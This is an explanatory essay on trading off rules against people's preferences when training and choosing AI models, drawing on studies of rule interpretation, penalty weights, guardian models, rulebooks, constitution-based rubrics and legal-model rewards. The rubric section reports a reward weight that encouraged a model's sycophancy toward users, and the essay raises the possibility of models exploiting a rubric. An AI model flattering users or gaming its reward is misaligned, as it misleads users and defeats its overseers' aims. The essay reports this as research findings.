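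When an investor chooses among portfolios at prices that no-arbitrage allows, the investor's preference should decide, because the investor's own money is at stake and no choice breaks a rule. A landlord choosing between a cheaper staircase and one safer than the building code requires has a weaker claim to decide alone, because the tenants bear the risk of a fall. The code permits both staircases, so an adviser would need another reason to recommend the safer one, such as a professional duty to people who use the building.

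### How people and models judge text against purpose

Some apparent conflicts between a rule and people's preferences are disagreements about what the rule means. *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025) compared how people and language models interpret four simple rules, including a restaurant's ban on dogs that was introduced to stop pets disturbing customers.

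| Who enters the restaurant | Breaks the text | Defeats the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A customer with an unruly dog | Yes | Yes |
| A blind customer with a well-trained guide dog | Yes | No |
| A customer with a naughty pet monkey | No | Yes |
| Colleagues meeting for dinner | No | No |

In one experiment, 115 people rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a person had broken a rule. Both the rule's text and its purpose affected their ratings. Violating the text raised ratings by about three points.

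The time people have to think also affects how they judge rule violations. In an earlier experiment that Nunes and colleagues describe, some participants had to answer within four seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds before answering. Breaking the rule's text raised the share who saw a violation by about 48 percentage points in the hurried group and 66 in the delayed group. Defeating the rule's purpose raised it by about 39 and 24 points, respectively. Hurried participants gave more weight to purpose and less to wording than delayed participants did, so two developers could collect different judgements about the same rule if their pay schemes led raters to work at different speeds.

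Language models also used both text and purpose, including in cases written after their training data ended, but they did not weigh them equally. When a prompt told the models to reflect for 15 seconds, Claude 3 Opus found a violation in 98% of cases that broke only the rule's text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in 70%. In cases that defeated only the rule's purpose, Claude found a violation in 24% and Gemini in 49%. If a company let a model settle such disputes, its choice of model would partly determine how much weight text and purpose received.

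Later tests used four newer, cheaper models and varied the instructions and the order of the scale. The correlation between a model's average ratings and people's was typically about 0.91, but easy cases can produce much of that correlation. If people rate the four restaurant cases 7, 5, 3 and 1 and a model rates them 7, 3, 5 and 1, the correlation is still 0.8, even though the model reverses people's judgement in both difficult cases.

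The models' answers also varied less than people's. In the first experiment, the typical standard deviation for a single case was 1.16 points among people and 0.59 across repeated runs of Claude 3 Opus. Using a model as the judge could therefore hide how much people disagree.

The participants judged whether someone had broken a rule, not whether the restaurant should admit that person. A participant can think the guide dog breaks the rule and still want the restaurant to seat its owner. In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act generally requires restaurants to admit service dogs. That law outranks the restaurant's rule, so no survey is needed to decide whether to admit the dog.

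### Penalties and constraints

When no higher rule settles a conflict, a developer can combine the two targets in training or in choosing between trained models. Suppose a firm has three versions of a specialist model. Clients' ratings give each an average preference score $p$ between 0 and 1, and a rule checker finds the share of its answers $v$ that break a rule. One way to combine the two is to subtract a penalty for violations:

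$$\text{score}=p-\lambda v.$$

| Model | Preference score | Violation rate | Score with $\lambda=1$ | Score with $\lambda=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A penalty weight below about 2.2 selects A, a weight from there up to 30 selects B, and a weight above 30 selects C. A hard constraint that allows no violations also selects C. In 10,000 answers, A would break the rules 1,000 times, B 100 times and C never.

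Someone must choose the weight, because neither the rules nor the clients' ratings supply it. The firm could try to value both preference gains and violations in money. If raising the preference score from 0 to 1 is worth $100 per answer to a client, and a violation costs the client $1,000 on average, the weight should be 10, and B wins. The firm still has to make a judgment, but putting it in money makes it easier to dispute. These estimates are much harder to defend when a violation injures someone other than the client.

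The firm can choose a limit on violations instead of a weight. With a limit of 2%, it would pick B, the best-liked model that meets the limit. Safe RLHF, a 2023 method, does something similar during training. It learns separate scores for helpfulness and harm and uses a penalty to enforce a limit on harm, which someone still has to choose.

A limit of zero violations is hard to test. Even if C broke no rules in 300 test cases, its true violation rate could still be 1%, the same as B's, because a model with that rate has about a 5% chance of passing 300 independent tests without a violation. The firm would need far more tests to tell C from B reliably.

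Keeping A and checking each answer before sending it might work better. If all of A's answers scored 0.9 on preference, and a perfect checker replaced the unlawful ones with C's, the average would be $0.9\times0.9+0.1\times0.4=0.85$ with no violations, which is better than B on both measures. But clients may like A partly because it offers unlawful deductions, in which case its lawful answers would score below 0.9.

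*Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) divides the work between a primary model and a more cautious guardian, which can be another model or a human expert. Suppose the primary model scores three possible answers 0.80, 0.75 and 0.40, and the threshold is 0.10. The top two scores are within 0.10 of each other, so the guardian chooses between those answers. If the second answer had scored 0.60, the system would have used the top one without consulting the guardian.

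A few hundred past cases are enough to set the threshold. The user chooses a limit $\alpha$ on the average loss, measured by how far the guardian's best option among those left to it falls short of its best option overall. With losses between 0 and 1 and $n$ past cases, the threshold must satisfy

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\alpha,$$

where $\hat R$ is the average loss in those cases. With 99 cases and a limit of 5%, $\hat R$ can be at most about 4%, and the gap allows for the small sample. The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the past ones, so a change in the law could invalidate it. It also covers only the average, and most of the remaining violations could affect one group of clients. If the guardian misunderstands the law, the method will control the wrong loss.

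### Ranking the rules

Hard constraints can rule out every option. If a broken-down lorry blocks a lane, a self-driving car may have to cross a solid line or stop where stopping is illegal. Abramowitz and Mattei (2025), in *Axiomatic Choice and the Decision-Evaluation Paradox*, call it an impasse when every possible decision violates the axioms.

A priority ordering avoids this by letting the car break a less important rule to obey a more important one. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed this for self-driving cars in 2019, calling it "rulebooks". If avoiding a collision ranks above staying in the lane, a car may cross a solid line to avoid a pedestrian, but not to save time.

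With a strict ordering, a lower priority matters only when the options tie on every higher one. If lawfulness ranks above clients' preferences, C beats B even if B breaks the rules only once in a million answers. A developer may therefore want to treat small differences in the violation rate as ties, but this can produce a circular ranking. Suppose differences of up to 0.01 count as ties, and add a model D with a preference score of 0.8 and a violation rate of 0.02. B beats C because they tie on lawfulness and B has the higher preference score. D beats B for the same reason. But C beats D on lawfulness, because their violation rates differ by 0.02.

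A fixed cut-off avoids the circularity. If every rate up to 0.01 counts as lawful enough, B and C both pass and B wins. The developer then has to justify the cut-off, just as they would a penalty weight.

Some rules can't be placed in such an ordering if the checker sees only the output, because they govern how someone reaches a decision. A system trained on past trials might predict exactly the verdict a jury would have reached, but a defendant it convicted would not have had a jury trial. Abramowitz and Mattei prove more generally that two rules can require the same outcome in every case even though one also requires a particular procedure, and that no model trained only on cases and outcomes can learn to tell them apart. The authority of a legal rule often depends partly on the procedure, so a program that reproduces all the right outcomes may still lack that authority.

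### Rubrics with adjustable weights

An expert rubric can include qualities that formal rules omit. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items, such as overstating certainty or facilitating a harmful act, and used 89 of them in their experiments. A language model scores each answer on each item, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. The initial weights come from rankings by a language model guided by the constitution.

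A developer can see the weights and change them one by one. For one of the three models tested, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, so the reward encouraged flattery even though the constitution discourages it. In an ordinary reward model, this flaw would have been much harder to find. Gaebler and colleagues turned the weight into a penalty, and models trained with it were much less influenced by whether users said they liked or disliked a text.

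A single answer often doesn't reveal sycophancy, because an honest adviser sometimes agrees with the client. The grader therefore compared the answer with new answers to the same question with the user's opinion removed. Similar comparisons can detect some violations of procedural rules, such as a ban on considering an applicant's sex.

The researchers also varied the weight on helpfulness, using requests where the more helpful of two answers was also the less safe. Raising the weight made all three models more helpful and more harmful, the same trade-off as between A and B. Gaebler and colleagues say their method does not determine which priorities to choose. It also can't directly control behaviour the rubric omits. The researchers trained models on the highest-scoring answers from a fixed set, so they didn't test what happens when a model can search for new ways to exploit the rubric.

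### Weighting preferences by rule violations

A patent's claims define what it protects, and some claims build on others. Claim 1 might cover "a chair with a seat and a hinge", and claim 2 "the chair of claim 1, wherein the hinge is steel". Claim 2 must be narrower than claim 1. If claim 2 mentioned "the spring", an examiner could reject it because no earlier text introduces a spring.

Yoo, Wu and Cao (2026), in *Pointer-Augmented Autoregressive Generation of Patent Claims with Joint Topology and Content Decoding*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to draft claims. The final stage used pairs of better and worse drafts, as in direct preference optimisation, but gave more weight to pairs with a very bad draft. A program scored each rejected draft $s$ out of 4.5, and training multiplied the pair's loss by

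$$\omega=1-\frac{s}{4.5}.$$

A rejected draft that scores 3.6 gets a weight of 0.2, while one that scores 0.9 gets 0.8, so the model learns four times as much from the second, other things being equal. Training with equal weights largely broke the model, and only 31.6% of its outputs were complete, readable sets of claims. Weighting drafts by score raised this to 84.2%. Part of the improvement came from smaller training steps, since equal weights with similarly reduced steps reached 71.4%. Each figure comes from a single run.

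Yoo and colleagues describe the weight as the degree of statutory violation, but 2.5 of the 4.5 points reward resemblance to the reference patent. The program gives 1.5 points for a similar number of claims, 0.5 for a similar length and 0.5 for similar words. A draft can differ from the reference in all these ways without breaking the law. People wrote the reference patents and examiners granted them, so the score partly reflects human judgement, though indirectly.

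During training, the program, rather than a human rater, ranked the model's own drafts or paired them with the granted claims. Afterwards, a patent attorney and a researcher in patent law rated 200 outputs without knowing which model had written them. They gave the full system an average of 4.05 out of 5, compared with 3.52 for a model trained only on granted claims. The difference reflects the system's other changes as well as the weighting. Yoo and colleagues warn that the automatic scores don't fully capture legal validity, and they want an expert to review every draft before filing.

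### What experts supplied to Thomson Reuters' model

Thomson Reuters, which sells legal databases and news, used a broader mix of rules and human judgement to train a model for law, tax and journalism. It trained an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba on pairs of better and worse answers, then used reinforcement learning with the 25 kinds of reward listed in *Thomson*. Programs calculate eight of them, and language models acting as judges supply the other 17.

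The programs check, for example, that a cited case exists in a database and that the written citation and the link lead to the same document. Another reward discourages the model from citing one source repeatedly. A language model judges whether the cited documents support the answer's claims. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, an uncited one 0.1 and a contradicted one 0, and the reward is the average of these scores. An answer with 19 supported claims and one contradicted claim therefore scores 0.95, even if the contradicted claim would lose the client's case.

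Other rewards come closer to a hard constraint. A drafting task has a rubric of four to six criteria, each scored from 1 to 7. A draft of the wrong type of document gets zero, however good it is otherwise. For other drafts, the software takes the geometric mean of the scores, which one low score reduces more than it would an ordinary average. Scores of 7, 7, 7 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5.5 but a geometric mean of 4.3. Good writing can still compensate for some weakness in legal substance, but less easily than in a weighted sum.

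Lawyers and other experts wrote questions in their own fields, without help from language models, and refined the rubrics. The developers used the experts' comparisons of answers to calibrate the judges. They also used an easier test to discard judges whose scores varied too much when they marked the same answer twice. A judge could pass that test and still consistently reward the wrong thing, and the developers treated agreement with experts as the basis for a valid reward.

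Thomson Reuters also used experts' preferences as one of the main tests of its finished system. In blind comparisons of legal conversations, experts preferred its answers to those of each of five OpenAI and Anthropic systems 54–64% of the time, and some of the remaining comparisons were ties. Its system could search licensed legal databases while the others searched the web, so its sources, rather than its training, may explain some of that preference.
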